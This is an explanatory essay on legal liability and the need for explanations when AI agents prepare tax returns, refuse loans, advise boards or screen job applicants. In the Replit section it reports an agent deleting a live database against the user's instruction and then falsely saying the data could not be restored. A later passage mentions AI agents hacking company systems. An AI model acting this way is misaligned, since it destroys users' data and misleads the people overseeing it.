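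The illustrator must also be able to prove what she claimed. Bloomberg Law's *U.S. Tax Court Sustains Deficiency Determination, Penalties for Failure to Substantiate Business* (2026) describes a taxpayer who had no adequate records for car expenses and no credible evidence of food expenses. The Tax Court, which hears disputes between taxpayers and the IRS, upheld the extra tax and the penalties.

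### What a human preparer risks

If the illustrator had paid an accountant to prepare her return, he would have had to exercise due diligence under Treasury Circular 230, the rulebook for lawyers, accountants and others who practise before the IRS. He could generally have relied in good faith on what she told him, but he would have had to ask further questions if her information looked incomplete. A floor plan and four emails about a studio don't show that nobody sleeps in the room, so he should have asked whether anyone does.

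He would also have had money at stake. Under *Section 6694* of the Internal Revenue Code, a preparer can owe a penalty for taking a position without "substantial authority", meaning legal support that is substantial compared with the authority on the other side, if he knew or should have known of the position. Weaker support can be enough if the return discloses the position. The penalty is the greater of $1,000 or half of what he earned from the return. According to PolicyRisk, it rises to the greater of $5,000 or 75% of those earnings if he wilfully understated the tax or recklessly ignored the rules. He can avoid the smaller penalty by showing that he had a good reason and acted in good faith.

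An accountant who charges $400 for a return could therefore lose $1,000 over a deduction that saves his client a couple of hundred dollars. It is less clear whether a company that sells a tax agent runs the same risk. The tax code exempts anyone who provides only typing or other mechanical help, and an agent that decides what to claim does more than that. But the company could argue that the client prepared her own return with its product.

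The IRS has been clearer about professionals who use AI. In June 2026 its Office of Professional Responsibility issued an alert, reprinted in full in *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026). Under the alert, professionals have to verify the facts, citations and calculations that AI produces. If they base written advice on a system whose logic is opaque, their reliance on it may be unreasonable. That comes close to telling accountants not to use an agent that can't explain itself, at least for advice. The alert doesn't cover a client who uses an agent without an accountant.

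### The penalty and the reasonable-cause defence

A taxpayer who claimed too much owes the missing tax, however the mistake happened. Whether she also owes a penalty depends on how she behaved. Section 6662 of the tax code imposes a 20% penalty on the part of an underpayment that results from negligence, which includes failing to make a reasonable attempt to comply with the law. The same penalty applies if the understatement is "substantial", meaning more than the greater of $5,000 or 10% of the correct tax.

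Section 6664 removes the penalty if the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith. The U.S. Tax Court's *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011) explains that judges decide this case by case and the most important factor is generally the taxpayer's effort to work out the right amount. The IRS must first produce evidence that a penalty is appropriate. The taxpayer must then persuade the court otherwise, so someone who can't explain an entry starts at a disadvantage.

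Relying on an adviser can count as reasonable cause. The leading test comes from *Neonatology Associates* (2000), a Tax Court case that Tax Notes publishes. A group of doctors had run large payments for life insurance through their companies' benefit plans, and the companies had deducted them. To escape the penalty, each taxpayer had to prove three things:

1. The adviser was a competent professional with enough expertise to justify relying on him.
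2. The taxpayer gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information.
3. The taxpayer actually relied in good faith on the adviser's judgment.

The doctors failed on all three. Their adviser was an insurance agent who stood to profit from the sale and had never claimed to be a tax professional. They said they had relied on lawyers' opinion letters but never produced one. They also pointed out that certified accountants had prepared their returns. The court replied that an accountant who prepares a return hasn't necessarily given an opinion on any item in it.

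The defence sometimes works. Federal Tax Procedure (2026), a blog, describes a recent case in which the Tax Court excused a couple named George from disputed penalties because they had reasonably relied on alliantgroup, a large firm that advises companies on research tax credits.

The illustrator would have trouble showing that she relied on a competent professional. Treasury regulations define advice as the analysis or conclusion of a person other than the taxpayer, and software isn't a person. She could argue that the company behind the agent reached the conclusion. But companies often tell customers to check the results, which makes it harder to argue that she was entitled to trust them. If the company charged her a share of her refund, it would also have profited from the deduction, much as the insurance agent profited from the policies.

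Whether she gave the agent the necessary information depends on what it asked her. She let it read her email, bank statements and lease, but none of these mentioned her sister's visits. To meet this part of the test, she would need a stored transcript of the agent's questions and her answers.

She would probably fail the requirement of actual reliance, because she never noticed the deduction and so couldn't have relied on the agent's judgment about it. If the agent had told her before she signed that it was claiming $750 because she used the room only for work, she would at least have had an opinion on that item to rely on. The same explanation would come too late after the IRS letter arrives, because she couldn't have relied on it in April.

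Official statements on the question are cautious and leave a lot open. *Is AI Generated Tax Advice Making the Grade?* (2024, updated January 2026), from the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, tells taxpayers not to rely solely on AI-generated advice and to review their returns carefully. Wood, a tax lawyer, goes further and attributes to the Service the view that relying on AI advice without having a professional check it is unlikely to count as reasonable. His prediction may well be right, but it is not a rule, and the updated page doesn't mention penalties.

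Courts haven't settled even the easier question of a client whose accountant used AI. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) left that question to "a future case."

Several judges have dealt with invented legal authorities, in court papers rather than tax returns. *A recipe for sanctions*, in the Journal of Accountancy, reports on *Clinco*, a 2026 Tax Court case about citations that AI had made up. *Tax Court Navigates AI Misuse Rules for Self-Represented Filers*, from Bloomberg Government, reports that the judge in *Khoja v. Commissioner* held a hearing about an IRS motion that cited a nonexistent case. An AI agent preparing a return could just as easily invent a rule about home offices, so an explanation that cites a rule is of little use until someone looks up the rule.

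Some lawyers would put that job on the person who uses the AI. Bloomberg Government's *Don't Trust AI, Always Verify. Tax Law Still Needs Humans* cites *United States v. Boyle* (1985), in which the Supreme Court separated legal advice, which can excuse a taxpayer, from routine tasks that she can't blame on someone else. The article treats checking that a legal authority exists as a routine task. That is a fair demand to make of a lawyer, but an illustrator may not know where to look, so she would need the agent to give her the source with the rule.

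### Taxpayers who blamed their software

People blamed tax software for their errors long before AI tax agents were sold, and they nearly always lost in court. Judges often quote a line from *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) that tax software is only as good as the information someone enters. Kiplinger's *Tax Error?* describes a woman who blamed TurboTax for several mistakes, such as using the business income form to report losses from selling securities, but still had to pay the penalty.

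Candice Busch and her husband paid $21,201.25 in mortgage interest, but their tax program accepted only whole dollars. It recorded a deduction of $2,120,125, according to Procedurally Taxing's *Honest Mistakes Happen But a Two Million Dollar Difference in Mortgage Interest*. The couple accepted that they owed the extra tax and fought only the 20% penalty. The judge agreed that people sometimes make honest mistakes, in an opinion quoted in Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple’s Penalty Defense*. But he upheld the penalty. Current Federal Tax Developments' *No Reasonable Cause Found for Understatement Caused by Data Entry Error* explains that the couple should have noticed an error of that size when they reviewed the return.

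Nobody seems to have doubted the Busches' account of the decimal point. It explained how the mistake got into the return, but they also needed to explain why they had left it there.

Kurt Olsen, a patent attorney at a national laboratory, could explain how a mistake got into his tax return and what he had done to avoid one. In 2007 his wife received interest from a trust set up by her mother's estate. The trust reported it on a Schedule K-1, a form the couple had never seen. Olsen bought a more advanced version of his tax software to handle it. He entered the trust's name and tax number correctly but made a mistake while copying the rest, and the interest never appeared on the return. He then ran the program's checks, which didn't catch the omission. The IRS said he owed $9,297 in tax and a penalty of $1,859. By the time of the trial only the penalty was in dispute, and the court cancelled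 it.

Olsen's explanation helped because the judge could check much of it. The return named the trust, which someone trying to hide its income would be unlikely to do, and it contained no similar mistakes. Buying the better software was evidence of effort. The judge also found him credible and noted in a footnote that his security clearance gave him a strong reason to report his income properly. Under Treasury regulations, an isolated error in copying or arithmetic is generally compatible with reasonable cause.

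The decision sets no precedent. Marr, in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, calls Olsen the first person to win in the Tax Court with the "TurboTax defense" and argues that the court was wrong to accept it. The label is a little misleading, because the court found that Olsen had made the mistake himself. That also limits how much his case can help the illustrator. Olsen made a copying error, whereas her agent assumed, without asking her, that she met a legal condition. She could compare the two mistakes if the agent had only misread a figure in her lease.

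Dealers Auto Auction lost a more recent case for lack of evidence. The company had to report large cash payments to the IRS, failed to do so correctly, and blamed its software. Gray Reed notes that the Tax Court rejected the IRS's claim that a software malfunction can never be a reasonable cause. But as Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information reporting failures* explains, the company never showed that its employees had entered the information correctly. A log of what they typed might have shown whether the employees were at fault.

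### An invented audit of the home-office deduction

The IRS disallows the $750 deduction because the sister's visits mean the back bedroom fails the exclusive-use rule. Suppose income tax and self-employment tax together take 30 cents of each extra dollar she earns, and the IRS charges interest at 7% a year, compounded daily. She pays the extra tax on 15 October 2027, 18 months after it was due.

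| | Agent can show its facts and rule | Agent can't |
|---|---|---|
| Tax: 30% of $750 | $225 | $225 |
| Interest on the tax | $25 | $25 |
| Penalty: 20% of $225 | $0, if the IRS accepts her defence | $45 |
| Interest on the penalty | $0 | $5 |
| Total | $250 | $300 |

She owes the first $250 either way. The $225 understatement is far below the $5,000 threshold for a substantial one, so the IRS can penalise her only for negligence or disregarding the rules.

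In the first version of the story, the agent quoted the rule to her in March and asked whether anyone used the room for anything but work. She replied that her sister stayed every other weekend and asked whether that mattered. The agent answered, wrongly, that short family visits don't count, so she owes the tax. But she can show the IRS the exchange, along with the floor plan and the emails. She told the truth, asked the right question and followed the answer, so it would be hard to say that she made no reasonable attempt to comply.

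She could still lose. An examiner might say that software isn't an adviser and that she could have found the correct rule on the IRS website in ten minutes. The explanation gives her a defence she wouldn't otherwise have, but no court has to accept it.

In the second version, the agent stored only the figure. She tells the IRS that the agent must have had a reason, but she doesn't know what it was, and she has to admit that she signed without noticing the entry. Her position is like the Busches', but her oversight is more forgivable because $750 stands out less on a return than $2 million. The examiner may still decide that signing a return without reading it is careless and charge her the $45.

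The sample decision record for the $750 falls between the two, because the agent noted that it had assumed exclusive use without asking. The record doesn't show that the illustrator made any effort herself, so it is a weak defence against the penalty.

A good record can hurt her. If it shows that the agent explained the rule correctly and she replied "claim it anyway", the IRS could use her words as evidence that she knew the claim wasn't allowed. She can't count on keeping the conversation secret. Thomson Reuters' *Tax Practitioner Warns of AI Accuracy, Privacy Risks* describes *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 case in which a man under criminal investigation had used a public AI chatbot to prepare his defence. The court ruled that attorney-client privilege didn't protect those conversations.

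Even if the sister never stayed and the deduction was correct, the illustrator could still have to pay the tax if she can't explain the deduction, because she has to prove that she qualifies. For one bedroom, she could do this without the agent by photographing the room and finding the lease. It would be much harder for forty small expenses that the agent had picked out of her bank statements, if it hadn't noted why each one was for business.

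Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $50, and most people in her position would pay. Olsen's mistake was large enough to make the difference worth arguing about.

Under Australia's Taxation Administration Act 1953, a taxpayer who gives a registered tax agent all the relevant information generally doesn't have to pay the penalty if the agent's carelessness makes the return false. She still owes the tax, and she has to prove that she supplied the information. This "safe harbour" is a rule that she can check in advance, whereas an American court weighs reliance on an adviser along with the other circumstances. It applies only to registered agents, so it wouldn't protect a taxpayer who used software on her own. If a registered firm prepared the illustrator's return with an AI agent, the exchange in March would be her proof that she had mentioned her sister.

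### How accurately AI systems prepare returns

How often taxpayers will need these defences depends on how often the agents are wrong. In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), Bock, Molisee and colleagues at the tax-software company Column Tax gave leading models all the information needed for 51 fairly simple federal returns. The models calculated fewer than a third of them correctly. They misused the tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility.

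The best models now do much better. *TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tested nine models, including some released in September 2026, on returns for 55 invented taxpayers for the 2025 tax year. Each model gets an empty return, a collection of IRS guidance and 30 minutes. It can learn some of the facts only by asking a simulated taxpayer the right question. The benchmark therefore tests for the mistake in the illustrator's case, where the agent assumed a fact it should have asked about.

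Claude Opus 5.5 did best on complete returns. In 64.0% of cases, it correctly filled in every field that a certified accountant had marked as important. Another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, filled in 91.9% of those fields correctly and reached the right final result on 81.8% of returns. These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the returns and test rules differ, but TaxLab looks like the harder test, so the improvement is probably real.

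Even so, the best model got something important wrong on more than a third of the returns. Vals AI's tests show that preparing a return takes more than knowing tax law. In *TaxEval*, which asks models tax questions, the top model scored 80.38% in September 2026. Vals AI has retired that test because the models' scores are now too close to tell them apart.

The person signing would not notice most of these errors. The Busches did not notice that their deduction was a hundred times too large, and a wrong answer to an eligibility question usually produces an ordinary-looking number. The TaxLab results suggest that even someone who knew the correct refund would miss many errors. Fable 5.1 got the final result right on 81.8% of returns, but no model got all the important fields right on more than 64.0%. Fable 5.1 therefore reached the correct result on at least 17.8% of returns despite a mistake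 in an important field. Such a mistake may be harmless this year and cause trouble later, for example if the return understates a loss that the taxpayer could carry forward.

Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2 times its average, so a company that uses it could have a person check those entries first. Weaker models' errors are spread more evenly, so their users would have to check everything. Giving GPT-6 Astra access to IRS documents raised its share of fully correct returns by 7.3 percentage points.

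An agent that names its source would also make outdated tax information easier to spot. A tax professor told CBS News that the IRS website has to keep information for earlier years, and that a chatbot may offer a taxpayer a deduction that no longer exists. A taxpayer who sees only the amount can't tell that the deduction has ended, but if the agent cites a page about the 2020 tax year, she can at least ask why it used that page.

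Some researchers want to move the calculation out of the language model altogether. The 2025 paper *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* joins a language model to a symbolic solver, a program that derives a result step by step from formal rules. The usual alternative is to give a model the statutes and the facts and ask it for the answer. With a solver, an auditor can follow every step that produced the number.

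TaxLab's answer key works on a similar principle. It has 3,142 rules, each linking one field on a form to an official source, and an accountant checked every rule. For any amount in a correct return, the program can trace how the rules lead from the taxpayer's facts to that amount. The illustrator needed an explanation close to this, though someone would still have to enter the information about her sister.

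## Business decisions: explaining to customers, owners and courts

A mistake on a tax return mostly harms the person who signed it, but a mistake by a company's AI agent often harms someone outside the company, so at least two people may want an explanation. The bakery's owner wants to know whether dropping the family mill was good for the bakery, including what the new mill charges, which other mills the purchasing agent compared, and whether the agent kept to its permissions. The miller wants to know what the agent had on record about him and whether it was true.

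The owner and the miller may need different explanations. Suppose the agent reports that the new mill will save $11,000 a year and deliver late about twice a year instead of six times. The owner can weigh that against nineteen years of goodwill, but the miller would find nothing in it to correct. If the agent instead writes to the miller that he lost the orders because of three late deliveries in spring, he can call to explain that the loading dock was closed. But that reason wouldn't tell the owner whether the new mill is any better.

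The law also treats the two explanations separately. Owners can demand theirs because they own the company. The miller has no right to an explanation from the bakery, but he would have a right to one from a lender that denied him a loan.

### A refused loan under US law

The miller finds a supermarket that will buy his flour, but it pays its bills after 90 days, so little money reaches his account over the summer. In September he applies for a personal loan of $20,000. The lender's AI agent reads his bank statements and credit file and gives him 57 points, below the 65 it needs to approve a loan.

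| Factor | His points | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Record of repaying debts | 28 | 30 |
| Existing debt compared with income | 20 | 25 |
| Deposits in the last three months | 5 | 25 |
| Time with his present bank | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 57 | 100 |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending, gives a rejected applicant a right to reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender generally has 30 days to tell an applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. An informal reply can also count as a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that issues the regulation, gives the example of a lender that tells someone it wouldn't approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy.

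Writing only that the miller didn't reach the lender's minimum score is expressly insufficient under Regulation B, even though the statement is true and might satisfy the lender's own risk manager.

The lender could also tick a box on the CFPB's sample form, which lists common reasons for a refusal. The closest reason is that his income is too low for the amount he wants, but his income is fine and the agent looked only at recent deposits. Under the instructions for the forms, which CustomsMobile reprints, ticking the closest reason isn't enough if the lender actually used a different one. For example, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

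The miller would learn from an adequate notice that deposits to his account from June to August were too low and that he hadn't been with his present bank for long. He can do something about the deposits, so he sends the lender the supermarket's unpaid invoice for $18,000, and an employee has the agent score him again with that payment included. He gets 15 points for deposits instead of 5, which brings his total to 67, and the agent approves the loan. If he had believed the box about his income, he might have given up and borrowed elsewhere at 19% interest instead of 11%, which would have cost him up to $1,600 more in the first year.

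Under Regulation B's official commentary, a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "recent deposits" might be enough. But the reasons must describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that uses a language model to write its refusal letters should therefore give it the reasons from the points table, so that the model doesn't have to guess them.

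The CFPB used to spell out what this meant for AI. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders using complex algorithms had to give specific reasons even if the algorithm made this difficult. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024) said that lenders using AI couldn't rely on the checklist in the sample forms if the reasons on it weren't the real ones.

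CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the agency withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments*, a law firm's bulletin, reports that the agency withdrew "multiple guidance items" on AI and credit refusals, presumably including the later circular. This removed an official warning to lenders that applicants could also quote. But the circulars only interpreted Regulation B, which still requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit and makes no exception for AI.

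### A right to an explanation in Europe

In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she wasn't creditworthy. When the customer, called CK in the court papers, asked how the firm had scored her, the firm replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating that her credit was very good.

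The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes an important decision about them by computer alone. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, even if the system is complex, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how.

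Neither the formula nor a detailed list of every step is enough, because few people could understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data about her would have changed the result. This uses the counterfactual test from earlier as an explanation. A European lender could do this by telling the miller that he would have got the loan if another $18,000 had reached his account, which is more than an American lender has to tell him.

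The Court also said that if the firm had used a different score from the one it sent CK, she was entitled to see the score it had used and to learn how the firm had reached it.

A harder question was how she could know that the explanation was true. An expert working for the Austrian court wanted the firm to give her the formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have compared her treatment with other people's. The court worried that the right to an explanation would be worthless if a company could send false information and nobody could check it.

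The Court of Justice didn't require this list. Its answer makes sense for most customers, who want to know what to do next and couldn't use a year of other people's scores. But a customer who suspects the explanation is false may need a court or a data-protection authority to check it.

The GDPR also has gaps. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so a lender may argue that the law doesn't apply if an employee approves each refusal. It protects people, not companies, so it wouldn't help a mill set up as a company.

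Article 86 of the EU's AI Act closes part of the first gap. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems, including those that score people for credit or screen job applicants, even if a person makes the final choice. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask what role the AI system played and what the main elements of the decision were. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide that right.

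In practice, lenders and employers may not have to comply with Article 86 before 2 December 2027. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for these high-risk systems, and Article 86 depends on those rules. A rejected borrower could argue that Article 86 already applies, because it is in a different chapter of the Act from the postponed duties. Choosing a flour supplier isn't on the high-risk list, so the miller would have no right to ask the bakery for its reasons even after December 2027.

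### What directors must be able to show

The bakery's owner can question her purchasing agent herself. In a larger company the owners are shareholders, who rely on directors to decide for them. Much of the US law on what directors owe shareholders comes from Delaware, where many large companies are registered. Under the "business judgment rule", courts there presume that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that a decision would benefit the company. Unless a shareholder can rebut this, for example by showing that the directors stood to gain personally, judges won't ask whether the decision was wise. Directors who can show that they decided properly are therefore protected even if the decision turns out to be wrong.

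The directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, couldn't show that they had informed themselves before approving the company's sale, so in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) Delaware's Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. They had approved the sale after a two-hour meeting at which the chief executive spoke for twenty minutes, and they hadn't read the agreement or asked how he had arrived at the price. The court ruled against them even though the buyer was offering far more than the shares were trading for. The case was settled for $23.5 million.

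Suppose the bakery chain grows until it has a board, and its agent recommends a five-year, $4 million contract with the new mill. The directors know only that the agent scored this mill highest, with 88 points. They approve the contract in ten minutes, relying on a number without asking where it came from, much as Trans Union's directors did.

A more careful board would ask which mills the agent compared, what it assumed about wheat prices, and whether another mill would be the better choice if wheat prices fell 20%. If the contract later loses money, the minutes will show what the directors asked and learned, and a court would probably leave their decision alone.

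Delaware law also protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, reports from its staff, or outside experts chosen with reasonable care. An AI agent doesn't fit easily among the staff and experts, because the statute refers to people. Directors might argue that its output is a company record. They would have a stronger claim to protection if the finance director checked the recommendation and presented it as her own report, since they could then question her.

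Directors don't need to understand how the model works internally, just as they don't need to be able to repeat an engineer's calculations. They might even be able to defend a decision without knowing the agent's reasons if they had studied three years of its forecasts and found them better than the managers'. But a good record on weekly flour orders is weak evidence that the agent's advice on a first five-year contract is sound. No Delaware court seems to have ruled on a board that followed an AI system without asking why. Judging by the older cases, an unexplained recommendation alone probably isn't enough to support a major decision.

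Careless directors seldom have to pay damages, because most large Delaware companies have charters that excuse them. But a charter can't excuse bad faith, and directors act in bad faith if they make no attempt to monitor a risk central to the business. After listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, a shareholder sued the directors, alleging that the board had no system for hearing about food safety. Delaware's Supreme Court let the case go ahead in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). A bakery's directors would run a similar risk if they let the purchasing agent handle suppliers' warnings about peanuts and never arranged to hear about any of them.

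An agent places thousands of orders each year, so directors need a system that flags the worrying ones, not a reason for each. All this protects the owners, but not necessarily the miller. The directors could question the agent for an hour about how it ranked the mills, and record every answer, without anyone discovering that it counted the closed dock against the miller.

### Air Canada's chatbot

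In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of the date on the ticket. It also linked to a page on the same website where the airline stated that it gave no such refunds after the trip. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, flew to Toronto and back, and asked for the difference, which Air Canada refused to pay.

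A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. The airline argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. Air Canada hadn't explained why customers should trust one page more than another, and it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages and C$161.14 in interest and fees.

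The false statement caused nearly all of the loss, since Moffatt could have asked for the reduction before flying. The airline's refusal to accept responsibility for it added the C$161.14, the cost of preparing a defence, and far more publicity than a refund would have brought. The chatbot only gave advice, but the airline's argument would be no better for an agent that sells the ticket. In *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the US law firm Dickinson Wright expects American courts to agree with the tribunal. It notes that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so the company has nobody else to blame.

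### Replit's deleted database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software from instructions in ordinary language. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was using it to build an application and had told it not to change anything without his permission. The agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When he asked whether he could restore the data, the agent told him he couldn't, but he tried anyway and recovered it.

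The deletion scared him badly and took up some of his time. If he had believed the agent's false report, he would also have had to rebuild the records or do without them, so the report would have done him more harm than the deletion. He could test the report in a few minutes by pressing a button, but few of the false explanations in earlier sections were so easy to check.

The agent also explained that it had "panicked". A person who had deleted a database might say the same, so there is reason to doubt that the word describes what happened inside a language model. Nor could anyone use that explanation to repair the product. A more useful explanation was that the agent had access to the live database while it was developing the application, and that the only safeguard was a written instruction. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would keep test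 databases separate from live ones.

### Job applicants and Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says that employers using Workday's hiring software turned him down for more than 100 jobs. He began to suspect that no human was reading his applications when a rejection arrived at 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, according to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*. He had no better evidence because nobody had told him how the decision was made.

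Mobley sued Workday in February 2023, arguing that its software disadvantages Black, older and disabled applicants. Other applicants have joined him. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that one of them, Jill Hughes, received rejections saying she didn't meet a job's minimum requirement when she did. Workday denies discriminating and says its customers make the hiring decisions.

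In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue, partly on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants to join the age claim. Her latest major ruling came on 22 June 2026. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that she let most of the amended claims proceed and dismissed only one, about Asian American applicants, on procedural grounds.

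Workday objected that California's law shouldn't protect people who live and apply for work elsewhere. The plaintiffs answered that the company designed, trained and ran its screening tools from its California headquarters. *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, explains that this was enough for the claims to survive at that early stage.

None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that the judge will hold a hearing in March on whether to approve a class action, a lawsuit in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. ITPro therefore goes too far when it reports that she has already approved one. An order of 7 October confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined the age claim.

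On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to reject the class action and break up the age group. Applicants must show that the software scored, sorted, ranked or screened them to belong to that group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday argues that nobody has shown its tools evaluated most of the applications, and that each employer sets up the software differently. The plaintiffs argue that the tools apply the same screening logic for every employer, according to Duane Morris.

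The missing explanations are therefore now part of the dispute. An applicant can't show that a tool scored her unless Workday or the employer stored the score and hands it over. If every rejection had named the tool, the score and the reason, the two sides could count the applicants affected. Such notices would also show where to look for discrimination, though proving it takes figures for many applicants. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, the court still hasn't reached the question of whether the software treated him unfairly.

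He is unusual in having sued. Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* reports that experts suspect such cases are rare because many applicants don't know that employers use AI. Even when applicants suspect AI and sue, an employer can win without the court deciding whether it used AI, as two recent cases described by Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy (2026) in *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* show. They add that the employer's account of its screening can still shape the claim against it.

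### Supplier contracts and the AI Agent Accountability Act

If the lender's agent refuses the miller for a false reason, the lender will want the company that sold the agent to bear the loss, but the contract may prevent this. Under Anthropic's terms for schools, the customer acknowledges that nobody should rely on factual claims in the AI's output without independently checking them, and is responsible for everything that happens under its account. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks terms of service, reports that Replit's terms make users "solely responsible" for judging the AI's output before they use it. Dickinson Wright reports that one of the largest providers, which it doesn't name, also uses the words "solely responsible" in its updated terms to describe businesses whose AI makes a mistake.

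These terms divide the loss between a supplier and its customer, but they don't bind the miller, who never agreed to them. He can still complain about the lender, which may then have to pay without recovering anything from the supplier. The terms also wouldn't protect the supplier if the law gave the miller a claim against it. Mobley is trying to establish such a claim against Workday.

Making the customer check the output is reasonable only if the customer is able to. Lemkin could check whether his database was restorable, but a lender can't check a score of 57 without knowing which deposits the agent counted. A business that accepts such a term should ask for decision records in the same contract. It may be able to get them even if the underlying model's developer doesn't promise any. Loyal Agents, a project that compared AI companies' consumer terms in April 2026, points out that a company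 building an agent on another company's model can accept duties to its own customers that the model's developer doesn't. A large bank can probably negotiate for decision records, but a bakery may have to choose another product to get them.

Two US senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy, want to make the developers of AI agents pay in some cases. They announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others. The law firm Dickinson Wright explains that existing federal hacking law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove against a company that didn't know what its agent was doing.

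The bill would lower that barrier, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers could face civil and criminal liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions with an agent they knew, or had reason to know, was capable of hacking. The bill would also apply to businesses that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. The US and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop such developers and businesses.

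Dickinson Wright describe businesses as facing both a law that moves liability towards suppliers and contracts that move it back, but the law and the contracts overlap less than this suggests. A contract can decide which company bears a loss, but it can't transfer a prison sentence from the developer's manager to the customer's. The provisions MeriTalk describes concern hacking, so they wouldn't help someone an agent had wrongly refused a loan, a job or an order for flour.

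Those provisions don't require an agent to explain itself, but they would give companies new reasons to keep records. A developer might need its test results to show what it knew about an agent's abilities, and a business might need records of the instructions and permissions it gave the agent to show that it hadn't been reckless. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley has said that he wants the rules to cover careless users as well as developers.

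A different bill with a similar name, Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, is more relevant to explanation. Warner published a draft in June 2026. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, Goodman (2026) writes that agents that shop or act online for consumers would owe them fiduciary duties. Goodman adds that consumers would have to be able to understand what the agents do, and that this isn't yet possible. Warner's draft covers agents that serve consumers, so it wouldn't give the miller a right to question the bakery's agent. It is uncertain whether either proposal will become law, since President Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation of AI.

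### The objection from trade secrets

Companies often object that explaining a decision would give away what makes their software valuable. Dun & Bradstreet used this argument against CK. According to the German-language data-protection blog datenschutz notizen, the firm wanted to keep its calculation method and exact data sources secret. This concern has some basis. A rival that learned the lender's points table could copy it without paying for the research. A dishonest applicant who knew about the three-month rule could borrow money from a friend, pass it through his account and get a loan he can't repay.

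But most explanations don't require the formula. When the lender tells the miller that his recent deposits were too low, it reveals one factor, which a rival could easily have guessed. The Court of Justice thought that a formula wouldn't be a proper explanation, so customers often have little need for the details a company most wants to hide. Testing an explanation with changed cases, as in the egg-farm example, doesn't require the code either.

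The objection is stronger when a company gives many precise explanations. Suppose the lender told every applicant his total score, and the score had four factors with ten levels each. A rival could work out the whole points table with 37 invented applications, by starting with one and changing one factor at a time. The lender can prevent this by checking who its applicants are and by giving reasons without the score. It would deal with borrowed deposits better by checking where large deposits come from than by withholding explanations from honest applicants.

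The Court of Justice decided that when an explanation depends on a real secret, the company must show the material to a court or a data-protection authority, which weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. An Austrian law generally denied people access whenever a trade secret was at risk, but the Court held that countries may not decide the matter in advance. European rules on trade secrets already let judges limit who may read a document or attend a hearing. A business customer, such as the bakery's owner, can more simply sign a confidentiality agreement and then ask the software company how it calculates the reliability score.

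The European solution takes so long that few people would pursue it over a small contract. CK's dispute was over a phone contract for €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her an explanation, or at least a proper reason for withholding one. The firm gave her nothing more, the city authority enforcing the ruling decided that she had already received enough, and she had to sue again. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling, and sent the case back to Vienna.
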